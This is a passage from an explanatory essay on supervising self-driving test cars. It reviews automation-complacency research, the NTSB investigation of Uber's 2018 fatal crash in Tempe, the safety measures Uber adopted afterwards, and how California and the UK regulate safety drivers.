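People who reacted more slowly also tended to feel more in control. George and colleagues suggested that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. They also considered complacency, but it doesn't fit well, because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. Whatever the cause, a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence of a low miss rate.

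Participants reported feeling responsible under both arrangements. George and colleagues concluded that telling people about their responsibility was enough to make them accept it, even when the system might have limited their ability to fulfil it. Likewise, a safety driver could sincerely accept the duty to intervene and still be unable to do so in time.

George and colleagues measured reaction times and near misses but reported no collision rate, so their experiment doesn't provide a value for m. They regard their results as preliminary because the sample was small and uniform, and participants in a simulator are not in danger. Every run also lasted under two minutes and included a failure, so participants had good reason to expect one even without the warning.

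### Drivers who stay alert

Some evidence from real roads is more encouraging. Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) studied people driving Teslas with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, and found that they stayed functionally vigilant, meaning attentive enough to take over when the car got into difficulty.

This is a serious objection to the pessimistic view. Drivers on public roads face real consequences, and they have had much longer to learn what their car can do than someone trying an unfamiliar system on a test track. If using automation that usually works inevitably made people complacent, these drivers should have shown it.

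The usual reply is that the cars failed often, and in ways their drivers knew about. Interviews with owners make this plausible. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta (which extended the assistance to city streets) why they switched the systems off. Users described cars that braked suddenly for no reason, steered jerkily, made unwanted lane changes and ran red lights. Many took over before anything had gone wrong because they expected trouble at a certain kind of junction or in bad weather.

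Taking over early is a good way for owners to stay safe because they can predict many of the failures, but it does not protect them from failures they have no reason to expect. It is less useful to safety drivers, who often have to wait and see how the software performs.

Fridman's result is good evidence that people can supervise a system with frequent, recognisable faults, but it isn't evidence of how well the same people would do after months without any. An owner's good record with familiar failures is also a poor guide to how they would handle the strange ones that remain after engineers have fixed the rest.

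Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their interviewees through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men, many of them engineers. Such enthusiasts may know their cars unusually well, and the interviews could not capture failures that drivers did not notice. Nordhoff's earlier research also found that some Autopilot users drove with their hands off the wheel, tricked the sensor that checks for hands, or slept. Some drivers may therefore supervise well while others supervise very badly, and a crash rate depends on both groups.

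### Do these results apply to paid safety drivers?

None of these experiments tested paid safety drivers. Failures were also far more frequent in the experiments than in a good prototype. The last row of the table comes from the invented test programme described earlier.

| Who was watching | What they had to do | How often the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in a flight simulation (Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992) | Two manual tasks as well as supervision | Two to seven times in ten minutes |
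| Drivers on a test track (Victor and colleagues) | Supervise the car | Once, after 30 minutes |
| Students and researchers in a driving simulator (George and colleagues) | Supervise or share the steering | Once in every run of under two minutes |
| Safety driver at the middle stage of the example | Supervise the car | Once in about twenty weeks |

Safety drivers have advantages over the people in the first three rows. A responsible employer selects them for their driving records, trains them for much longer than the ten minutes of practice in the 1992 experiment, and bans phones. They know that the car is unfinished. A technician's call-outs could also reveal, before the driver has to brake, that the software has missed a stationary car. These advantages make it reasonable for Waymo to expect trained operators to do better than ordinary drivers.

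But safety drivers do this work for hours a day over months, while the longest of these experiments lasted about two hours. Drivers see the car handle the same junction correctly hundreds of times, which gives them much more reason to trust it than half an hour on a test track would. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also become complacent, so training can't safely be assumed to prevent complacency. People in experiments also know they are being studied, which probably makes them more careful than they would be alone in a car at night.

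A developer therefore can't assume that its safety drivers will miss 28% of failures because people on a test track did, or almost none because Tesla drivers stayed alert. The causes of missed failures are more likely to carry over than the percentages, because paid drivers can also come to expect a car to do what it has always done.

Waymo's Phoenix data do come from trained operators, but they include no measured miss rate that could settle the matter.

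## What happened when Uber relied on a single driver in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The detailed public record of the crash shows that the paid safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, missed a critical failure and had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

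The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had given up several safeguards in its test programme, each for a practical reason, and by the night of the crash the programme depended almost entirely on one driver's attention.

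Vasquez had a good record at Uber. She had completed at least three weeks of training, her managers had never reprimanded her, and she had earned a performance reward at the end of 2017. She had travelled the 11.2-mile test route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's fleet had covered the same route about 50,000 times.

Uber also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its drivers routinely encountered them, and it trained drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. The software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be about to cross. It could predict this only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian, so Uber was relying on the driver to handle this hazard.

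### The safeguards Uber gave up

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put the usual two people in each car, a driver and a colleague who noted anything out of the ordinary on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told the NTSB that having one person per car let it run more cars.

The tablet made the second job easier, since a driver could log most events with one or two touches. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat alongside who might notice a hazard or object if the driver used a phone. Brad Templeton raised this problem after the NTSB's preliminary findings, asking in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* why Uber had told lone drivers to look at their consoles.

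Uber had also set the emergency braking that came with the car, a Volvo XC90, to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's system could warn the driver of a pedestrian or cyclist ahead and brake if the driver did nothing. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for turning it off. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so their signals might interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands if both systems sent them. These were real engineering problems, which Uber solved after the crash. Until then, a driver who engaged the automation lost a protection that every ordinary owner of the same model had.

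Uber's own software could brake in an emergency, but only within limits. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the force of gravity, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second but received no alert that it had begun.

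If the danger remained after one second, the software braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its permitted braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Uber introduced the pause because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and Uber didn't want the car to manoeuvre violently in response. The NTSB accepted that a pause could be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that prevented hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. The NTSB said this combination made the driver the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

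Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Uber had good reason to think phone use was a recurring problem. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

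Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that both Uber's management and its driver had become complacent. He thought the company had removed the second person from the car partly because "everything was going so well". Uber gave a different explanation, but Landsberg's interpretation is plausible, because a manager who sees thousands of uneventful trips has much the same reason to relax as the person in the car.

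### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software predicted her path poorly. It put each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and then predicted a path from the usual behaviour of that class and the object's previous positions. If the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. If it could not classify an object, it treated the object as stationary.

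| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software reclasses her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Her class switches between vehicle and unknown object; the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
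| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | She becomes an unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | She becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and the one-second pause begins |
| About 1 | 43 mph | Vasquez looks up |
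| 0.2 | 41 mph | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez begins to steer, which disengages the automation |

The car slowed slightly before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because it had reacted to Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing the one-second pause would not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. Only 1.2 seconds remained when the software detected the emergency. The main failure came earlier, during the four seconds in which the software repeatedly lost track of which way Herzberg was walking.

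Camera footage shows Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes before the crash, she did so 23 times. On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had put her own phone in her bag and was attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it.

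About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but the one on Mill Avenue came a fifth of a second before impact. Alerts like the earlier one may also teach a driver to expect a warning when something goes wrong, although Uber's procedures required her to watch the road continuously.

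### Would anything have stopped the car?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The four seconds count from when the radar first detected her. The car was finishing a bend at that point, and drivers tend to look along their own lane in a bend, so even an attentive driver might not have seen her immediately. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

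This calculation is cautious because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. At the braking force police measured on that road, a stop from 44 mph takes roughly 70 feet. The driver would therefore have had about 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, after leaving the bend to start braking.

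Drivers may fail to avoid a crash even when they have enough time. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a human-factors specialist and expert witness, disputes the NTSB's conclusion. He argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg too, because her clothes and bicycle were dark and she approached from the side at a place where drivers do not expect pedestrians.

Four days after the crash, police tested visibility with an officer of similar height and clothing who held a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car at the same time of night, saw her when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. This is strong evidence that Herzberg was visible, but weak evidence that a normal driver would have noticed her, because the officer knew someone was there and was driving at 5 mph. A supervising driver may also hesitate after seeing a hazard. In the test-track experiments,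 28% of drivers hesitated for too long. The NTSB said an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time, which is reasonable but doesn't show that any attentive driver would have prevented the crash.

Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo braking system. Volvo simulated the crash with that system active and no response from the driver. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, because these were not known exactly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

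These results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, but an impact below 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph.

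An independent test still supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the speed of the crash towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore very probably have made the crash less severe, and may well have prevented it.

### A layer of redundancy

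The NTSB wrote that Uber removed "a layer of safety redundancy" when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and again when it dropped the second person. In the engineering sense, these two safeguards were only loosely redundant, and Vasquez, the driver, was not redundant at all.

Volvo's braking system and the second person were partial backups for the driver. The braking system could prevent some collisions when the driver failed to, but it could not stop the car from running a red light. The second person could call out a hazard or tell the driver to put the phone away. Neither could have supervised the car without someone at the wheel.

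A partial backup is still valuable if it fails for different reasons than the system it backs up. Volvo's system had its own sensors and software, so the mistakes Uber's software made about Herzberg would not have affected it. Uber's emergency braking relied on the classifications that were already wrong, so it came too late for the same reason the car had not slowed down earlier. Replacing Volvo's system with Uber's therefore removed more protection than one would expect from counting the layers.

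Vasquez would have been unnecessary only if the software had been acceptably safe without her. The car was in effect unsupervised for the five seconds she looked down, and it did not slow for a person crossing a lit road in front of it. One failure doesn't show how often the software would have failed. But Uber had no evidence that the software failed rarely enough to do without a driver, and it knew that the software handled people crossing away from crosswalks poorly.

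The NTSB described the driver's role inconsistently. It called the driver the primary countermeasure in an emergency, which is accurate. Elsewhere it described constant human monitoring as a layer of redundancy that an automated driving system makes it possible to remove. That is the purpose of a finished system, but Uber's was unfinished. The Volvo had an automatic brake to back up a person who was actively steering, but when Uber's software drove, the car had no independent brake and the driver was only watching.

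### The dispute over the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by overseeing testing insufficiently.

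Koopman (2019) praised the investigation but thought much of the public discussion had missed its main lesson. He labelled each of the popular explanations "not the point", including the software's confusion about Herzberg, the disabled Volvo brakes and the inattentive driver. As in his 2018 essay, he expected a test car to have defects and held that avoiding the pedestrian was the safety driver's job. Because drivers predictably become complacent, he added, a company has to check continually that they are paying attention. If it dismissed one driver and changed nothing else, the next would fall into the same habits.

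He also rejected the argument that one death is a small loss compared with the roughly 100 people whom human drivers killed in the United States the same day. Ordinary American cars travel around 500 million miles for each pedestrian they kill. At that rate, a test fleet that covered five million miles would have about a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian. One death is not enough to calculate a rate from, but it is hard to dismiss as a normal consequence of driving.

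Koopman's argument is persuasive about what other developers should learn, because the next car will have different defects and its driver will be distracted by something else. It is less convincing on emergency braking. He accepted that Volvo's system would have had a good chance of helping, but discounted this because it only "improves the odds". Every safeguard only improves the odds, including a well-supervised driver, so a developer that expects drivers to miss some failures has good reason to keep a second, independent braking system.

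Green agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion that Vasquez was the probable cause "astonishing", because the investigators had explained that people are very poor at watching reliable automation and that Uber had put her in this position. Green suspects that they chose the human action closest in time to the crash. If so, they applied the rule inconsistently, because the software also failed in the last few seconds and they did not list that failure as a cause.

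This is a fair criticism. Under its rules, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, but most readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame, and the finding lists the driver first and the company second. But the order is more defensible than Green allows. If the driver was the main safeguard, her failure to watch was the most direct explanation of the crash, even though it doesn't explain why Uber depended on her so heavily.

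Green goes further and argues that "automation complacency" explains nothing. In his view, investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But a camera had recorded Vasquez not watching for half an hour before the crash, so investigators did not have to infer it. Laboratory experiments have also produced the same effect. His objection works better against calling complacency a personal flaw, which distracts from the working conditions that produce it.

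Those conditions don't fully account for what Vasquez did, either. The research predicts that a supervisor's attention will drift and reactions will slow, but not that a supervisor will start a television show before setting off, against a rule she had been taught. Her many uneventful laps probably explain why this felt safe to her, and the 18 earlier violations show that she was not unusual, but she could still have chosen not to do it.

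Two of Green's claims are hard to reconcile. He holds that the driver's looking away made no difference, because a supervisor watching the road would probably also have hit Herzberg. He also names Uber's failure to counter complacency as one of the two major causes of the crash. If an alert driver would not have prevented the crash, then countering complacency would not have either, and most of the responsibility would shift to the software and the disabled brakes. That would not excuse Uber, because it would have been testing at 45 mph at night with a main safeguard that could not work.

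Green considered Herzberg herself the other major cause. She could see the car's headlights, knew which direction traffic came from and could have waited. The NTSB agreed that her crossing was unsafe. But a developer can't control what pedestrians do, and this behaviour was predictable. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and the median had a brick feature that looked like a path. Uber had to plan for people crossing there, including people who are drunk, distracted or very young.

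### The legal outcome

Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Judge David Garbarino of Maricopa County Superior Court accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

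Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the same article. Green writes in *Death By Uber 1* that the company "escaped all liability". That seems too broad given the settlement, but he is right to contrast the company's outcome with the driver's. Only the driver was convicted, although the investigators had traced several causes of the crash to her employer's decisions.

### What Uber changed

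Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. By then it had reversed most of the decisions that had left Vasquez as the only safeguard.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
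| Volvo's warning and braking | Off when the software drove | Always on |
| Response to an emergency | One-second pause; no hard braking just to soften a crash | No pause; emergency braking even if it can only soften a crash |
| Limit on how abruptly the car brakes | 5 metres per second cubed | 20 metres per second cubed |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Crossing not assumed as a goal; previous positions lost when the class changed | Crossing treated as a possible goal; previous positions kept |
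| Checks on attention | Recordings that managers seldom watched | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber also gave new recruits at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operated a test car, and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. It set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager. Before the crash, its head of operations had also served as safety manager, with no background in safety management.

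Lowering the speed may have helped the driver as much as any of the new equipment. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45. The driver also has more time to notice a hazard. But Uber could learn little about the faster roads it had tested on before by driving a one-mile loop at 25 mph.

Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of safety in general, because the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle. The second person, the attention camera and the Volvo brakes protect better against mistakes that nobody has yet seen.

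Koopman (2018), in *Uber ATG Safety Report*, judged the new approach to road testing reasonable by industry standards at the time, but left open whether Uber could make the finished vehicle safe. The NTSB also credited the company with real improvement and recommended that it complete a formal safety management system; Uber expected this to take four to five years. In 2020, Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024.

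## What makes human supervision good enough for testing on public roads?

Uber added several safeguards after the Tempe crash, but these don't by themselves show that a car and its driver are safe enough together. A developer can try to show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman and Osyk argue that a safety case for road testing must support three claims: the supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time, the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and the system fails in ways that people can supervise.

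A developer needs safety drivers who are alert and skilled, and a car whose failures leave them enough time to react. An alert driver who lacks skill can still swerve into a motorcycle, and even a skilled driver can't react in time if the car leaves its lane within half a second.

### Evidence for the three claims

A developer could show that drivers are alert and quick enough by recording where they look over whole shifts and measuring how fast they respond to failures, especially after hours without a problem. The average response time isn't enough, because the slowest responses cause the crashes. Suppose drivers take one second on average, but 5% of responses take longer than 2.5 seconds. If a failure leaves 2.3 seconds to react, as in the earlier example of a stopped truck, drivers will respond too late at least 5% of the time.

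What drivers say about their own attention is weaker evidence. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China. Twenty-four said supervising took much more attention than driving, few had noticed their attention fall, and some said it rose the longer they drove. They may be partly right, because they worked on unpredictable city streets, took regular breaks and risked their own lives if they missed something. But Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might not have wanted to admit to lapses. Drivers also may not notice when their minds wander.

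A developer can plant failures on a closed course to show that drivers handle them correctly. The car might drift towards a barrier or fail to brake for a dummy, while instruments record what the driver does and whether the car responds. By the statistical rule given earlier, 75 correct responses in a row would support a miss rate below one in 25. The developer could collect that many in days, but the result would apply only to the failures tested and to drivers who expect them.

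The tests should also include alarming situations that the software is handling well, where the right response is to leave it alone. Of the 26 drivers, 21 told Chu and colleagues that they preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software might be right. Acting on that preference lowers the miss rate, m, but raises c, the rate of crashes that drivers cause by taking over.

Whether safety drivers can supervise a system's failures depends on its software. Engineers can review logged takeovers and simulated failures to calculate what share left the driver too little time to act, and no driver could achieve a miss rate lower than that share.

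This evidence goes out of date whenever the software changes. One driver told Chu and colleagues about an update with many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. Another nearly hit an obstacle after a remote engineer told him the car was fixed. A developer that measured its drivers' miss rate on last month's version can't assume the rate is the same on the current one.

### Measures that reduce the miss rate

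Driving more slowly gives the safety driver more time to react. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 150 feet ahead and the software doesn't respond. At 45 mph a hard stop takes about 97 feet, which leaves the driver 0.8 seconds to start braking. At 25 mph it takes about 30 feet and leaves 3.3 seconds. But testing at low speed teaches little about faster roads, and slow, hesitant cars annoy and surprise other people. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that overcautious software made their cars more likely to be hit from behind, so they had to watch the mirrors as well.

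A second person can warn the driver, but has to notice the problem and speak before the driver can respond, so a warning helps little with a failure that leaves the driver only one second to react. The second person's job also matters. One driver in China said that the engineer in his car, who was too busy to do everything, taught him some code so that he could help tune the program. If a driver does this while the car is moving, having a second person makes supervision worse.

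Shift limits reduce fatigue. The drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, half the usual stint in the United States in 2018. One still called the work exhausting and "very brain-intensive". Some drivers in the test-track experiments trusted the car too much after only half an hour, and a break doesn't remind such drivers that the car can fail.

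Most of the interviewed drivers had trained for weeks or months, first on proving grounds and then on city streets, and one said that about half his group had failed the exams. But many found the theory hard to apply. One had learned in training that the radar often missed low objects, but said it took a frightening incident on the road to absorb this. A developer could stage such incidents on a closed course instead. Many drivers also said that their companies paid less attention to their understanding of the car once they were no longer novices. Each update can make a driver's expectations wrong, so retesting drivers after major software changes makes more sense than retesting them only once a year.

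In July 2026, SAE International published *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, a procedure for certifying test drivers' skills through approved examiners. The procedure should help employers choose between candidates, but a certificate can't show that its holder knows the current software or will still be watching closely after six uneventful months.

An independent automatic brake can prevent some crashes after everyone in the car has missed the hazard. It works only for hazards its own sensors recognise, and if it brakes when there is no hazard, another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

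Simulation and track tests reduce the number of failures that the safety driver has to catch. Engineers can run each new version through situations that earlier versions failed in and check that old faults haven't returned, although they can't test a situation that nobody thought to include. They also have to decide which faults to fix first, and a rare fault that no driver could catch may matter more for safety during testing than a common one that every driver catches.

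Several modest measures together can prevent many crashes. In the invented middle-stage programme, the car crashes five times per million miles, against a target of two. A second person who prevents a quarter of those crashes lowers the rate to 3.75, and an independent brake that prevents half of the rest lowers it to about 1.9, just meeting the target. But the crashes that two people fail to prevent are probably the difficult ones, such as those involving a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and the brake may do worse on these than on the average hazard.

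### A camera that checks what the driver has seen

Many attention monitors check only whether the driver is facing the road. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to determine whether the driver had looked at the people and vehicles near the car. Seven people took turns playing the safety driver on a fixed route in Sydney, completing 25 laps in total.

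An infrared camera filmed the driver's face. Software located the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw, and used these four points to calculate how far the head was turned left or right. Meanwhile, the car's front cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side.

The researchers then compared the direction of the driver's head with that of each object. An object in a central zone 10 degrees wide counted in full, and one in a 5-degree peripheral zone counted half. They focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street, and calculated what percentage of the vehicles and pedestrians the driver had looked at. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without labelled examples, sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention.

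All seven drivers showed regular attention on their first lap, but five later had at least one low-attention lap. On the regular laps, drivers looked at 30% to 60% of the vehicles the car had detected. On the low-attention laps where nearly everything around the car was a vehicle, they looked at no more than 20%. Gerling Konrad and colleagues interpret this drop in attention as automation complacency.

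That may be right, but the evidence is weak. One driver, who did seven laps, accounts for five of the ten low-attention laps. The system also counted parked cars, and someone passing the same parked cars for the third time has less reason to look at them. The algorithm had to divide the laps into two groups, so "low" only means lower than on the other laps. The experiment didn't test whether attention on those laps was too low for the driver to take over safely.

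The method would need changes before a developer could rely on it. It measures only left and right movements of the head, so it could count a driver looking straight down at a phone as having seen whatever was directly ahead. It doesn't detect drowsiness. Its 15-metre range is also short, because a car at 45 mph covers that distance in three-quarters of a second.

A harder problem is that the monitor relies on the car's own detection software. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, which is when the driver matters most, the monitor can't register that the driver has missed the same person. A simpler camera that sounds an alarm whenever the driver looks away from the road doesn't have this weakness, and would cut short lapses like the 26.5 seconds that Rafaela Vasquez spent looking down on an earlier lap in Tempe. Neither camera can show whether a driver who sees a hazard will act on it.

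### The industry's guidance

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), usually called J3018, is the industry's guidance for testing prototypes with a driver aboard. SAE first issued it in 2015. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the 2015 edition largely ignored the backup driver, and SAE added guidance on the role after the Tempe crash. The current edition, from December 2020, incorporates the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice on selecting, training and overseeing drivers.

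J3018 recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. Managers should explain any update that affects how the vehicle performs, and testers should report unexpected behaviour accurately so that engineers can find its cause. Nobody should adjust the driving software during a test until a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. Developers should check that equipment they add doesn't interfere with the vehicle's original systems. Uber had avoided such a conflict by turning off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

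This is sensible advice, and the interviews in China suggest why it is needed. One driver told Chu and colleagues that engineers gave drivers only a rough idea of each new version and didn't know when it might malfunction.

SAE International calls its guidance preliminary. The guidance doesn't cover remote test drivers, because too little is known about them. It also leaves out the collection and storage of data on vehicle and driver performance, although a developer needs that data to show that its drivers respond in time.

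Following J3018 is voluntary unless a law or regulator requires it. In *Testimony on SB 379 (Opposition)*, Koopman (2022) opposed a Kansas bill that would have allowed an unlimited number of large trucks to operate without a safety driver, and asked senators to make developers certify that they comply with J3018. Certification would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore the guidance, but a company can follow every recommendation and still not know its drivers' miss rate.

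### The rules in California and the United Kingdom

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of a set of rules approved in April 2026, requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, know the limits of the technology and be able to take over immediately. Drivers must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies them.

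The developer must train drivers on its own system and in recovering from hazardous situations, and match the training to each driver's experience and the system's maturity. Before using public roads, it must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble those roads as closely as practicable. It must also give the department a description of its safety case, which outside experts may help review. This applies even when a safety driver will be aboard.

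The British government relies more on guidance. Its code of practice, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), covers trials with a safety driver. The government revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify its expectations for these trials. Driverless pilots come under a separate scheme. Its guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), describes the safety driver in an ordinary trial as someone "ready, able and willing" to resume control.

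British developers can also follow *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a specification from BSI, the national standards body. It sets requirements for a trial's safety case and safety management, and applies to trials where someone inside the vehicle continuously monitors it and can intervene.

California and the United Kingdom both expect a continuously attentive human and a safety case. California's approach is easier to enforce, because a developer can't test there without a permit. But a clean driving record is weak evidence of how well someone will supervise a car that hardly ever fails. California's sections on test drivers don't require a second person, a camera to monitor attention or a measured response time. They limit working hours only for heavy vehicles, by applying the ordinary rules for truck drivers. A developer could meet these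 requirements with one driver alone in the car, as Uber had in Tempe. Much therefore depends on whether the department's reviewers ask for evidence of how well drivers supervise.

### Who bears the cost

A developer might reasonably object that strict supervision makes testing too slow and expensive. Suppose a second employee costs $40 an hour and the car covers 25 miles in that time. Over a million miles, the employee costs $1.6 million and, in the invented programme, prevents 1.25 crashes. That is $1.28 million per crash prevented, far more than the damage many crashes do.

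Weak supervision saves the developer money, but pedestrians and other drivers suffer most of the extra crashes. They haven't agreed to the testing and won't share the profits. California requires developers to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which makes them bear some of the cost, but compensation can't undo a death. A developer that can't afford a second person can instead lower the car's speed, keep an independent brake switched on or drive fewer miles.

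The objection has more force if self-driving cars will eventually save many lives, because slower testing would delay that benefit. The benefit depends on the cars becoming safer than human drivers, which the tests have not yet shown. Weak supervision can also delay testing, as when Uber's road tests stopped for nine months after the Tempe crash.

Safety drivers can also be penalised for the software's mistakes. When Chu and colleagues did their interviews in 2022, Chinese law held the driver responsible for traffic violations even if the software had caused them. Companies might pay some compensation, but they couldn't restore the points that drivers lost from their licences. Eight of the 26 drivers said their employers would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One explained that drivers who take over just before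 a crash may be blamed for contributing to it, but have failed to do their job if they don't take over.

Strict penalties may make drivers more careful, as Chu and colleagues accept. They also give drivers a reason to hide near misses and lapses of attention, which a developer must know about to measure its miss rate. An employer could still dismiss someone for watching television at the wheel but let drivers report ordinary lapses without punishment.

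## When is a system mature enough to take the human out?

Developers can remove the safety driver once the car would be acceptably safe without one. This is hard to establish while the driver is still aboard, because a good driver prevents the crashes that would show how often the software fails.

### The case for removal

People supervise automation badly, and probably get worse at it as the automation improves. Once the software rarely fails, a safety driver's takeovers may cause more crashes than they prevent.

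A safety driver can also make it easier for a developer to tolerate defects. Uber, for example, relied on its drivers to respond to people crossing outside crosswalks. A company that intends to run its cars without drivers can't do this, so it has to build software that detects its own faults, fit backup brakes and steering, and give the car a way to stop safely when something breaks.

Around 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees prototypes that could drive on highways, to use for their commutes. The employees had agreed to watch the road, and cameras filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the footage showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. He added that they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google gave up on a product that needed its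 user to supervise, and aimed for a car with no human fallback.

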